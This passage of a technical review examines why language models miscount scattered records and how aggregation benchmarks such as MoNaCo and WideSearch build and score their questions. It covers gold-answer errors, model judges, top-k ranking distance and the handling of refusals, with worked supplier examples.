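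None of this makes counting in one pass impossible in principle. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys work that compares transformers with fixed-depth circuits, including circuits built from majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are on. Such a circuit can count by testing every possible threshold in parallel. The difficulty for a transformer is learning an exact method and carrying it out with limited precision.

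When a model lists records, it finds one more at each step, and each item it writes becomes part of the text for the next step. It therefore doesn't have to tell 20 from 21 in a single average. If each of the N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct count is (1 − γ)^N, as in the HoloBench example. Shan and colleagues added a small allowance for other errors and predicted median accuracy to within about 4 percentage points at counts they had left out of the fit.

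Each step is more likely to fail in a longer passage. With five records and reasoning on, Gemma-4-E4B was right every time at 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time at 20,000. By the formula, that is a failure rate of about 15% per record, at which the model would almost never count 40 records correctly. Models can also list items that aren't in the text. When Yehudai and colleagues asked the small model Gemma 2 to count step by step, it often lost its place and added such items.

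Listing also takes more computation as the number of items grows. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters and asked which of two appeared more often. Direct answers depended too heavily on the last few letters. With reasoning, the models weighted all positions nearly equally, but they wrote much more as the series got longer.

### A dispute about direct answers

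Some evidence suggests that a model can have the right count internally and still give the wrong number. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models to count lists of 3 to 15 words in brackets. When a model was wrong, a simple classifier could read the correct count from the model's internal vectors 85% to 96% of the time. One of the models, Qwen 2.5-32B, was always right about lists of ten common words but right only 5% of the time with eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, likewise attributes counting errors to converting an internal count into digits.

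The two accounts may apply to different inputs. Length is a good clue to the number of items in a short, unbroken bracketed list, but not for records scattered through 10,000 tokens. In Shan and colleagues' passages, a classifier reading the vector at "Total:" found the correct count only 67% of the time for Qwen and 58% for Gemma. For scattered records, the count often seems to be unclear before the model writes it.

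### Which failures this explains

The mechanism is consistent with the gains from written-out reasoning on HoloBench and CorpusQA, and may also explain why exact counts in Oolong remain difficult even for models that reason. A model that errs on one message in a thousand would have only an 11% chance of getting through 2,200 text messages without a mistake, assuming it didn't run out of tokens first.

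This account can't explain a count that is wrong because the search missed some documents. In the World Cup example, vector RAG had found only 13 of the 22 tournaments, so listing them carefully would still have given 13. It also doesn't cover errors from unclear questions, misread units or duplicate documents. Shan and colleagues' records all follow one template and never repeat a city, so the models seldom had to judge whether something counted as a record, which is part of the task in Oolong and most real archives.

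Shan and colleagues examined the inner workings of only two small models, mostly with ten records or fewer, and some of the head-switching tests used only ten lists per model. They tested larger models only for accuracy. In passages of up to 100,000 tokens, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.1% to 72.7% and Gemma-4-31B's from 39.7% to 87.6%. The leading commercial models may count differently. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) partly describes how one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, uses many heads together to estimate the number of characters in a line, but counting scattered records is a different task.

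Asking any model for a list is still useful, because a program can count the items exactly and a person can check each one against its source. This check catches false inclusions and duplicates, but finding missed records requires going back to the documents.

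## MoNaCo: natural questions that need dozens of Wikipedia pages

Some questions in the earlier tests have little practical use, such as how many invented audit scores an essay contains or which résumé about interior design has the highest ID. Programs and templates produced many of the tests' questions, which makes the answers easy to compute but doesn't show how well models answer questions people care about. MoNaCo, which Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues published in January 2026, has 1,315 questions written by people and answered from Wikipedia. One is what the three most common professions are among the fathers of best-actress Oscar winners. Another, whether women in Europe are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones, takes 719 pages to answer.

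The average question needs 43.3 pages, but the median is 12, so fewer than half need dozens. About 45% of questions include an aggregation step.

### How people wrote the questions

Twenty-four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Each received a short description of a person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, and wrote questions that would interest that person. They also saw seven keywords and five sample questions meant for other personas. They were not shown any documents or answers, so they could not start from a fact and write a question to fit it.

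To test whether MoNaCo's questions looked natural, Wolfson and colleagues showed 18 graduate students 900 questions from nine datasets without naming the sources. The students thought a machine had written 20% of the MoNaCo questions, compared with 7% of those from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They attributed 49% of the MoNaCo questions to experts, compared with 13% for Natural Questions. Questions from partly machine-generated datasets looked less natural. These datasets include questions such as "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?", which only someone who already knew the answer would ask.

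The study shows that the questions are believable, but not that people often ask them, since a paid worker imagining a history professor may not want to know the same things as a real one.

### From a question to a top three

Experienced workers divided each question into steps. A person answers some of the steps from Wikipedia, and a program carries out the rest using 31 operations, including counting, sorting and taking a maximum. The Oscar question has five steps and needs 75 pages. One way to write the steps is:

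1. List the winners of the Oscar for best actress (a person).
2. Find the profession of each winner's father (a person, with a separate question for each winner).
3. Count the winners for each profession (a program).
4. Sort the professions by that count (a program).
5. Return the first three (a program).

For every answer, the worker recorded the page and the sentence or table column that supports it. The result still depends on how people count and label the answers. Katharine Hepburn won four times, so her father could count once or four times. He was a urologist. If one worker writes "urologist" for him and another writes "doctor" for a different father, a program that groups identical words will treat them as two professions.

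The full dataset has 90,773 of these smaller questions. Workers earned $0.20 for a single answer and $0.50 for a list, and at least two people answered each list question. That comes to roughly $25,000, or $19 for each of the 1,315 questions, which helps explain why most tests generate their questions instead.

For single answers, GPT-4o answered the same question, and a second worker was brought in if the first worker and the model disagreed. A mistake that both made would pass this check. For lists, two workers had to agree on more than 77% of the longer list, and only the items they shared became the gold list. Suppose one worker lists ten items and the other nine, with eight in common. If everything they wrote is correct, there are at least 11 items, but the gold list has 8. A system that found all 11 would have three correct items marked wrong, and a count based on the gold list would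 be too low. Wolfson and colleagues also reviewed every final answer, though a review could easily overlook one missing item among hundreds.

### Fifteen models answering from memory

In the main experiment, the models had no documents and no search. A model judge, GPT-4.1, matched the items in each answer to the gold answer, and numerical answers got partial credit for being close. The scores out of 100 were:

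| Model | Version or test date | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o* | March 2025 | 63.3 | 52.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3* | May 2025 | 62.3 | 53.4 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 55.0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 62.5 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
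| DeepSeek-R1 | April 2025 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2025 | 58.1 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B* | March 2025 | 56.0 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| o3-mini | April 2025 | 59.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo* | May 2024 | 56.3 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B* | May 2025 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 70B* | May 2024 | 55.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2 72B* | July 2024 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 |

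The starred models have no built-in reasoning mode. Their prompts included 21 worked examples with every intermediate answer written out, which raised GPT-4o's score from 49.0 to 55.1. Telling the models to think step by step, without such examples, did not help.

The *MoNaCo Leaderboard* lists the same 15 models, none newer than GPT-5. The University of Pennsylvania's July summary, *MoNaCo* (2026), still names o3 as the best model. It also concludes that reasoning over large document collections is unsolved for current AI agents, but the experiments don't support this because none of them tested an agent.

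### Partly right and perfectly right

o3 had an average F1 of 61.2 but answered only 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Each perfect answer has an F1 of 100, so those questions contribute 38.7 points to the average. The other 61.3% of questions contribute the remaining 22.5 points, which is an average of about 37 each. Many of o3's imperfect answers were therefore a long way from complete. A list of 20 with one item missing would score 97.

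Long lists would produce a gap between average F1 and the share of perfect answers even if a model knew nearly everything, because small chances of missing an item add up, as they do in HoloBench's counts. A model that includes each correct item 95% of the time and adds nothing false would average an F1 of about 97 on lists of 20 items, but only 36% of those lists would be perfect. With five items, 77% of the lists would be perfect.

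All 15 models had higher precision than recall, so misses were the bigger problem, although false inclusions were common too. The imbalance grows with the length of the list. Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 8,549 intermediate list questions separately, again without documents:

| Items in the gold list | Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4,812 | 68.9 | 61.1 |
| 6–10 | 1,312 | 72.8 | 65.6 |
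| 11–20 | 1,064 | 73.1 | 61.7 |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1 | 53.5 |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8 | 27.6 |
| Over 500 | 18 | 80.8 | 2.5 |

At its rates for 21 to 100 items, GPT-4o would answer a question with 60 correct items by naming 32 of them and 8 wrong ones, so counting its list would give 40 instead of 60. On the 18 longest lists, Llama 3 70B had a recall of 19.0, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o, although Llama did worse overall. GPT-4o probably stopped writing early on these questions, so its recall there may understate how many correct items it could have named.

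On the full questions, every model's F1 fell as the number of pages or intermediate answers rose. o3 and GPT-5 did about as well as the others on small questions but clearly better on those that needed more than 20 pages. The number of pages may not be the only cause, since questions that need more pages may also have longer answers or concern more obscure facts.

### Adding the evidence

Wolfson and colleagues then gave two models documents, without the worked examples. In one version, the prompt contained all the gold evidence. In the other, the keyword formula BM25 searched 80 million Wikipedia paragraphs, tables and lists and passed on the first 20 results. The F1 scores were:

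| Model | Memory only | 20 retrieved documents | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 37.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.7 | 35.1 | 58.8 |

Supplying all the evidence added only about 10 points. The models still had to combine it, and some questions need more than a thousand tables and passages. Wolfson and colleagues do not explain how they fitted the largest evidence sets into the prompt, so truncation may account for some of the errors. Mistakes in the gold answers would also lower the score.

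Both models scored about 12 points lower with retrieval than without documents, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant results. They seem to have relied on retrieved fragments instead of their own fairly good memory, much as the systems in the World Cup test did. But one keyword search is a poor way to find the leaders of several hundred parties, and an agent that searched for each party separately could do much better.

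### WideSearch: filling in a whole table

A wrong answer to a MoNaCo question doesn't show which of the 719 pages a model overlooked. *WideSearch*, by Wong, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), makes omissions visible by asking for a whole table. The researchers adapted its 200 tasks from real user requests, half in English and half in Chinese, and removed tasks that a model could answer completely from memory. An agent receives the column headings and fills in the rows from the open web. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with its date, tour, country, city and venue, and the correct table has 533 rows.

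The test has three scores. Item F1 gives credit for each correct cell, and row F1 gives credit only for rows in which every cell is correct. The success rate counts a table only if it has no errors, missing rows or extra rows.

OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026) includes an example that shows how far the scores can diverge. The task was to list the abortion clinics operating in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, in a table with five columns. The correct table has six clinics. The model found three and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them, so 14 of its 15 cells were correct, out of 30 in the full table:

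item F1 = 2 · 14 / (15 + 30) = 62.2%

row F1 = 2 · 2 / (3 + 6) = 44.4%

whole table = 0

An item score of 62% may sound respectable, but someone using this table would not learn that half of the clinics existed.

OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, ran the test again in August 2026. The table compares its best result for each model with some of the original results and with *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system of cooperating agents from July:

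| System | Date | Item F1 | Row F1 | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 2025 | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6% |
| o3, several agents | 2025 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1% |
| People working alone | 2025 | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20% |
| SearchOS | July 2026 | 80.3 | 56.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 84.0 | – | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 83.4 | – | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | August 2026 | 77.1 | – | 20.0% |
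| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 68.2 | – | 20.2% |

The best success rate in the original paper was 5.1%, and Wong and colleagues' 2026 conference version gives 7%. The models of August 2026 complete about a fifth of the tables, roughly as many as people working alone, though the human figure comes from only 20 tasks. OpenRouter used 100 of the 200 tasks for the two GPT-5.6 results. It also let the models read only excerpts from search results, so its scores might be higher with full web pages.

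Item F1 ranges from 68 to 84 across OpenRouter's four models, but all four complete 20% to 22% of the tables. The better models apparently fill in more of the difficult tables without finishing them. The average correct table has about 1,470 cells, so even one error per thousand cells would usually spoil it. Some later papers nevertheless report only item F1, which doesn't show how many tables were complete. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that item F1 rises from 72.8% to 79.0% when many agents share the work, and *Web$hell* (2026) also uses item F1 alone.

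Even when Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, 128 times on each task and kept the best result, the success rate stayed below 20%, although item F1 came close to 80. A user would do worse, because choosing the best of 128 tables requires knowing the answer.

Here too, agents miss correct items more often than they include wrong ones. The o3 agents had an item precision of 67.2 and a recall of 54.5. SearchOS raised these to 83.9 and 79.7, which narrowed the gap. In one case from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to list economic growth for every country in sub-Saharan Africa. It searched once, found mainly regional totals and stopped. In another, it reported a University of Houston admission requirement as Harvard's. A Korean version of the test, *Ko-WideSearch*, found that agents identified the right set of items but often failed to complete their rows.

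### What a public collection gains and loses

Questions based on Wikipedia and the open web can resemble real research, and the evidence is realistically untidy. In MoNaCo, 68% of it comes from tables and most of the rest from sentences. But as with the World Cup questions, models already know much of the material. Without reading a page, o3 scored 61.2 on MoNaCo, so that score is a poor guide to how well it would count a company's contracts. The problem can also grow with time, because MoNaCo and WideSearch are both public. OpenRouter warns that models may memorise the WideSearch questions, and an agent with web access might find the published answers.

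Wolfson and colleagues expect 16.1% of MoNaCo's answers to change every year and another 34.1% every few years, so a system that correctly lists today's party leaders can lose marks. Testers can avoid this by asking about the date when workers found each answer, which the dataset records, or by using only the roughly 650 questions with permanent answers. WideSearch avoids much of this problem by putting dates in its questions, as in the concert example.

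Disputes over meaning are harder to remove. One MoNaCo question depends on who the "leading French Impressionists" were, and another on which parties are left-wing. Wolfson and colleagues argue that such questions have clear answers once Wikipedia is the only source, and cite the agreement between workers on list questions. However, two workers' lists could count as agreeing even if more than a fifth of their items were in dispute.

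## How answers are scored and what each score hides

People can disagree about which items belong in an answer, and also about how to mark it. The nine main tests use different rules:

| Test | Corpus | Source of the gold answer | Answer type | Scoring rule | Evidence scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA | Over 2,000 résumés | Program, with matches checked by DeepSeek-V3 | Count, document ID or list of IDs | Token F1 | Yes, document F1 |
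| AggBench | 16,294 chunks | Model labels corrected by people | Count | Count error | Yes, evidence recall |
| Hotels | 350 generated pages | Records behind the pages | Short answer | Model judge | No |
| World Cup | 22 Wikipedia pages | Records compiled by hand | Short answer | Model judge | No |
| HoloBench | 4,000 to 64,000 tokens | SQL on existing tables | One or more rows | Model judge, row by row | No |
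| CorpusQA | 92,500 to 7.84 million tokens | SQL on values that models extracted | Number, percentage, short text or list | Model judge | No |
| Oolong | 1,000 to 4 million tokens | Labels of existing datasets, fans' records | Mostly a label, user, date or count | Exact match, with partial credit for counts | No |
| MoNaCo | Wikipedia | People's answers, combined by a program | Mostly lists and numbers | Precision, recall and F1 from a model judge | No |
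| WideSearch | Open web | Tables compiled by people | Table | Item F1, row F1, whole table | No |

Only GlobalQA and AggBench score the evidence separately from the answer. Oolong and most HoloBench runs don't need this, because the model receives all the text. On the other tests, a low score alone doesn't show whether a system failed to find the relevant documents or misread them.

### Twelve suppliers

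Suppose a company has files on 200 suppliers, 12 of which broke a safety rule. System A finds nine of the offenders, wrongly adds three innocent suppliers and answers 12. System B finds eleven, adds no one and answers 11. These are their results under rules from the tests, with lower numbers better for the two count errors and higher numbers better for the rest:

| Rule | Applied to | System A | System B |
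|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Number | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute count error (AggBench) | Number | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised count error (AggBench) | Number | 0 | 0.08 |
| Partial credit (Oolong) | Number | 1 | 0.75 |
| Similarity (MoNaCo) | Number | 1 | 0.92 |
| Set F1 | Names | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 1/12 off for each missing or extra name (ScalableRAG's judge) | Names | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Share of the correct names given (HoloBench) | Names | 0.75 | 0.92 |
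| Whole list correct (WideSearch) | Names | 0 | 0 |

System A scores better under every rule that uses the number, but System B scores at least as well under every rule that uses the names. If the company acted on System A's list, it would accuse three innocent suppliers and miss three offenders.

With y true items, M misses and F false inclusions, the system reports y − M + F items, so

count error = |F − M|

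list errors = F + M

set F1 = 2(y − M) / (2y − M + F)

A missed item lowers a count and a false inclusion raises it, so the two errors offset each other, whereas in a list they add up. A correct list therefore guarantees a correct count, but a system can also reach the correct count from a wrong list. If twelve suppliers match the question, for example, a system that picked twelve others would still get full marks for answering 12.

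System A was lucky. If both systems kept the same error rates over many such questions, with independent errors, System A's count would be exactly right about 18% of the time and System B's about 35%. System B would then rank first on a long enough test, even by exact match. But more questions don't help if the errors are systematic. If System B always missed one supplier because that supplier's report was an unreadable scan, System B's count would never be right. On AggBench, plain RAG had a lower count error than DFA across the whole test, even though it found almost none of the evidence.

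Zhu and colleagues define a system's count as the size of the set of entities it predicts, and their annotations identify the correct entities. AggBench could therefore report set F1 without new labelling for any system that lists the entities it counted.

Some rules for scoring lists don't penalize extra items. Under HoloBench's rule, a system that named all 200 suppliers would score 1. Koshorek and colleagues report a second measure with the same weakness, answer recall, which is the share of claims in the gold answer that the reply covers. On World Cup, o3 without documents scored 0.80 by this measure and 0.71 when the judge had to call each answer right or wrong.

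*CMASS* (2026), a collection of tests for search agents, has a relaxed rule that instead ignores missing items and accepts any part of the correct list, as long as the reply adds nothing wrong. System B passes and System A fails, but a system that named only one offender would also pass. The strict version requires the complete list with no additions, and both systems fail it.

### Maximum questions

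Suppose the company now asks which offender has the largest contract, and the systems' mistakes are unrelated to contract size. System B is right if that offender is among the eleven it found, which happens 92% of the time. System A is right only if one of the nine offenders it found has the largest contract among 15 suppliers (the twelve offenders and the three innocent suppliers it added), which happens 9/15, or 60%, of the time. If the company asks for the three offenders with the largest contracts, System B gets all three right 75% of the time and System A 18%.

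One wrongly included item can displace the true maximum. If one of the innocent suppliers has the largest contract, System A's answer is wrong no matter how many offenders it found.

A reply can also give the right name with the wrong value, as Amin's graph system did with Delaware and its subsidiaries. Such a reply would get full marks if exact match were applied only to the name, but none if it were applied to the whole answer. Oolong asks which user has the most messages with a given label but not how many, so a model can get full marks even if its count is badly wrong.

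When a question asks only for the value, partial credit can reward a system for finding the wrong item. If the largest contract is worth £5 million and the second largest £4.8 million, a system that missed the largest and answered £4.8 million would score 0.96 under MoNaCo's similarity formula. The same system would score zero if the question asked for the supplier's name.

Scoring also needs a rule for ties. Bertsch and colleagues tell models to ignore months in which two labels tie, and offer "same frequency as" as an answer when a question compares two labels. Their question about the most common label has no such option, so it is fair only when one label is more common than every other.

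A test that stores only one gold answer when several are correct can badly understate a system's accuracy. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) examined the answers that a system was marked wrong for on a test of questions about dates and events. On simple questions, 371 of the 406 answers marked wrong were correct but missing from the test's answer key, as were 226 of 1,012 on medium questions.

### Order in a top-k list

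Set F1 ignores order. Comparing lists position by position is too harsh, because one extra item at the top pushes every item below it down one place. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar proposed a measure that compares pairs of items instead in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003).

Take every pair of items from the two lists combined. The pair costs 1 if the lists disagree about which item comes first, and 0 if they agree. An item on a list counts as ahead of any item left off it. If both items are on one list and neither is on the other, the second list gives no information about their order, so the pair costs a fixed amount p, usually 0 or ½. The distance is

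K = (pairs in the opposite order) + p × (pairs that one list leaves out entirely)

Two lists of k items with no items in common have the largest possible distance, k² + p·k(k − 1). For five items and p = 0, this distance is 25.

Suppose the correct top five is P, Q, R, S, T, and X and Y don't belong. With p = 0, five possible replies compare as follows:

| Reply | Items in the right place | Set F1 | Distance |
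|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P, R, S, T | 3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| P, Q, R, S, X | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| P, Q, R, X, Y | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| X, P, Q, R, S | 0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| T, S, R, Q, P | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

A misplaced decimal point might produce the fourth reply. It ranks X ahead of P, Q, R and S, but X is not in the correct list, which makes four disagreements. The fifth is that the reply includes X and leaves out T, while the correct list does the opposite. The other pairs agree. Set F1 is the same as for the second reply, even though X came last there and caused little disagreement.

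The value of p affects only the third reply's distance. That reply leaves out both S and T, and the correct list leaves out both X and Y, so using p = ½ instead of p = 0 increases the distance from 4 to 5.

This distance measure counts a swap of first and second place the same as a swap of fourth and fifth, although only the first swap changes the maximum. It also ignores values, so swapping two contracts £10 apart counts as much as swapping two that are £10 million apart. It would still improve the scoring of GlobalQA's sorting questions, because the token F1 that Luo and colleagues use gives a completely reversed list full marks.

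### Correcting a count but not a maximum

The correction used on the 1,000 contracts works for any count with known error rates. Let t be the true share of documents that qualify, d the detection rate (the share of qualifying documents that the system accepts) and f the false-inclusion rate (the share of the others that it accepts). The share it accepts in total is

observed share = d·t + f·(1 − t)

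and solving for t gives

true share = (observed share − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the 1,000 contracts, of which the model accepted 57.2 on average, it gives

(0.0572 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.04

or 40 contracts, as before.

The corrected count depends heavily on the false-inclusion rate. Checking 300 irrelevant contracts by hand would turn up six false inclusions on average, but could easily turn up four or eight. Four would give a corrected count of about 47, and eight would give 33. The number of contracts the model accepts also varies by chance between archives. Error rates measured on one question may not hold for the next, since a model that easily recognises a governing-law clause may be less accurate on an unusual termination right.

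No similar formula can recover a maximum, because a maximum depends on which contracts the errors affect, while a count depends only on how many errors of each kind there are. Two archives could have the same error rates and produce the same list of 57 accepted contracts, yet the top contract could be correctly accepted in one and wrongly accepted in the other.

It works better to read a few of the accepted contracts, starting with the most valuable and rejecting each one that doesn't qualify until one does. This would mean reading about one and a half contracts on average. If the model read the values correctly, it would raise the chance of finding the true maximum from a little under two-thirds to 95%. For the top five, it would mean reading seven or eight contracts and would raise the chance of a fully correct answer from about 11% to 77%. The remaining failures come from relevant contracts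 that the model missed. This check can't replace the formula for a count, because it leaves most of the accepted contracts unread.

### Wrong gold answers

All these rules assume that the gold answer is right, but how often it is varies widely. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of list answers from Wikipedia tables, one person wrote each question and a second checked it. A later audit of 481 questions found eight errors, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). Most came from ambiguous wording rather than wrong facts.

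Machine-written questions can be much worse. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that require a system to identify something, look up its properties and do a calculation. Expert reviewers found only 76% of 354 questions valid. Out-of-date or incorrect source data caused 30 of the errors, ambiguous descriptions caused 24, and details invented by the language model caused 19. Without such a review, a system that made no mistakes could still be marked wrong on almost a quarter of the questions.

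*CMASS* lists defects in existing tests, including a gold count of 8 that should have been 7. A question about the earliest year among "1958 comedy films" had the gold answer 1958, so a system could answer it without searching.

Many disputes have no clear right answer. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a question whose gold total is $720, including $500 that the user had paid to attend a workshop. One model left out the $500, answered $220 and scored zero. The auditors first classed the gold answer as a clear error, but reclassified it as borderline after finding the payment in the conversation.

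*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) measured how often ambiguous questions led to disputable scores for TallyMem, a system that answers questions about an agent's stored memory by calculating over its contents. With Qwen3-32B, TallyMem got 214 of 630 questions wrong. In 26 of those cases, it had used a defensible reading of an ambiguous question, but the gold answer was based on another.

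A second program can catch coding mistakes in gold answers. Hasson and colleagues recalculated all 100 answers for their congressional hearings with separately written code, and the results matched every time. But both programs could use the same wrong definition. The first program found attendance lists by searching for the labels "Present:" and "Members present:", which appear in 50 of the 75 transcripts. If a clerk used another heading, a second program that searched for the same two labels would miss the list too.

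### What model judges accept

Exact match often rejects correct answers because of their wording, which is why six of the nine main tests use a model judge for at least part of the marking. The judge's instructions then become part of the scoring rule. Wolfson and colleagues give theirs this formula for numbers:

similarity = 1 − |gold − reply| / max(|gold|, |reply|)

Guesses of half and twice the true count both score 0.5, so unlike AggBench's normalised error, this formula doesn't favour low guesses. It suits counts but not years. If the gold answer is 2000 and the judge treats the year as an ordinary number, a reply of 1950 scores 0.975.

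Under the same instructions, the judge should accept a number within "1 to 5.5 percentage points" of the gold answer, which conflicts with the formula. If the gold answer is 20% and the reply is 25%, the judge should call the reply correct but give it a similarity of 0.80. It is also unclear what a percentage point means for a count. If it means 1% of the count, a judge could accept 95 when the answer is 100, whereas Hasson and colleagues' judge gives zero to a count that is off by one.

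When the answer is a list, MoNaCo's judge has to count the items in the reply, and precision depends on that count. If 50 of a reply's 60 items are correct, precision is 83%, but if the judge counts only 55 items, it will report 91%. Wolfson and colleagues ask models to separate their answers with commas, so a program could do most of this counting.

Two judges can agree about one system and disagree about another, so a check of a judge on one system's replies is weak evidence of how well it will mark another's. In Hasson and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave nearly the same scores to ScalableRAG on Hotels. But for GraphRAG, which builds a network of facts from the documents, they gave 35.5 and 14.0 on the congressional hearings, and 23.5 and 5.9 on FinanceBench. On the hearings, GraphRAG's exact match score was 1.0 and its token F1 was 25.2, so its replies often shared words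 with the gold answer without matching it. Such replies probably leave more to the judge's discretion.

Scores can change from run to run even with the same models and questions. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* reports two passes over 470 questions. The system failed 20 questions in the first pass and 23 in the second, with 18 failed in both. Seven questions switched between right and wrong, so a difference of two or three questions between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

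### Refusals

Most of these rules give a refusal the same score as a wrong answer. Hasson and colleagues' judge gives zero for "insufficient evidence" whenever a gold answer exists, and both *CMASS* rules fail an empty reply. MoNaCo's instructions require models to answer even if their information is out of date. These rules therefore encourage a system that has found only half the evidence to guess rather than decline.

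Refusals are hard to include in an average count error because they contain no number. If testers drop refusals, a system can improve its average by declining hard questions. If they record each refusal as a count of zero, declining to count the suppliers gets a normalised error of 1, the same as answering 24. Reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately avoids both problems. Readers can then decide how much a wrong answer matters, as in the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 on Oolong.

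### What a reader needs to locate the failure

To find where System A went wrong, a reader needs its evidence recall and its list of names as well as its final answer. If it retrieved files on all twelve offenders, it missed three by misreading the files, but if it retrieved files on only nine, the search failed to find the other three. A reader can see the three false inclusions in the list of names but not in the total of 12. If System A had listed 12 names but answered 13, it would have miscounted.

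As with AggBench, a reader also needs the score of the best constant guess to see how much of a result a system could get without reading the documents. Oolong includes a guessing baseline, but its guess for a count may not be the best constant.

Giving a model the gold evidence, meaning all the evidence it needs to answer, separates retrieval errors from errors made afterward. On MoNaCo, replacing the 20 retrieved documents with the gold evidence raised GPT-4o's F1 by about 21 points, but left it about 41 points short of a perfect score. Precision with the gold evidence was 67.3 and recall was 56.1, so GPT-4o still left out many correct items.

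*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* traces the causes of TallyMem's 214 wrong answers and finds that none came from running the calculation. In 66 cases, the system had no calculated result to work from. Every part of the query had failed a check against the stored evidence in 43 of these, and the system had declined to write a query in 20. Another 51 errors came from queries that interpreted the question differently from the gold answer, including the 26 defensible readings.

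The study then gave four other models the same calculated results. They correctly answered 39.3% of the questions where Qwen3-32B had misused a sound result, but only 18.1% of those where the query itself was faulty. Switching to another language model would therefore fix more errors of the first kind than of the second.
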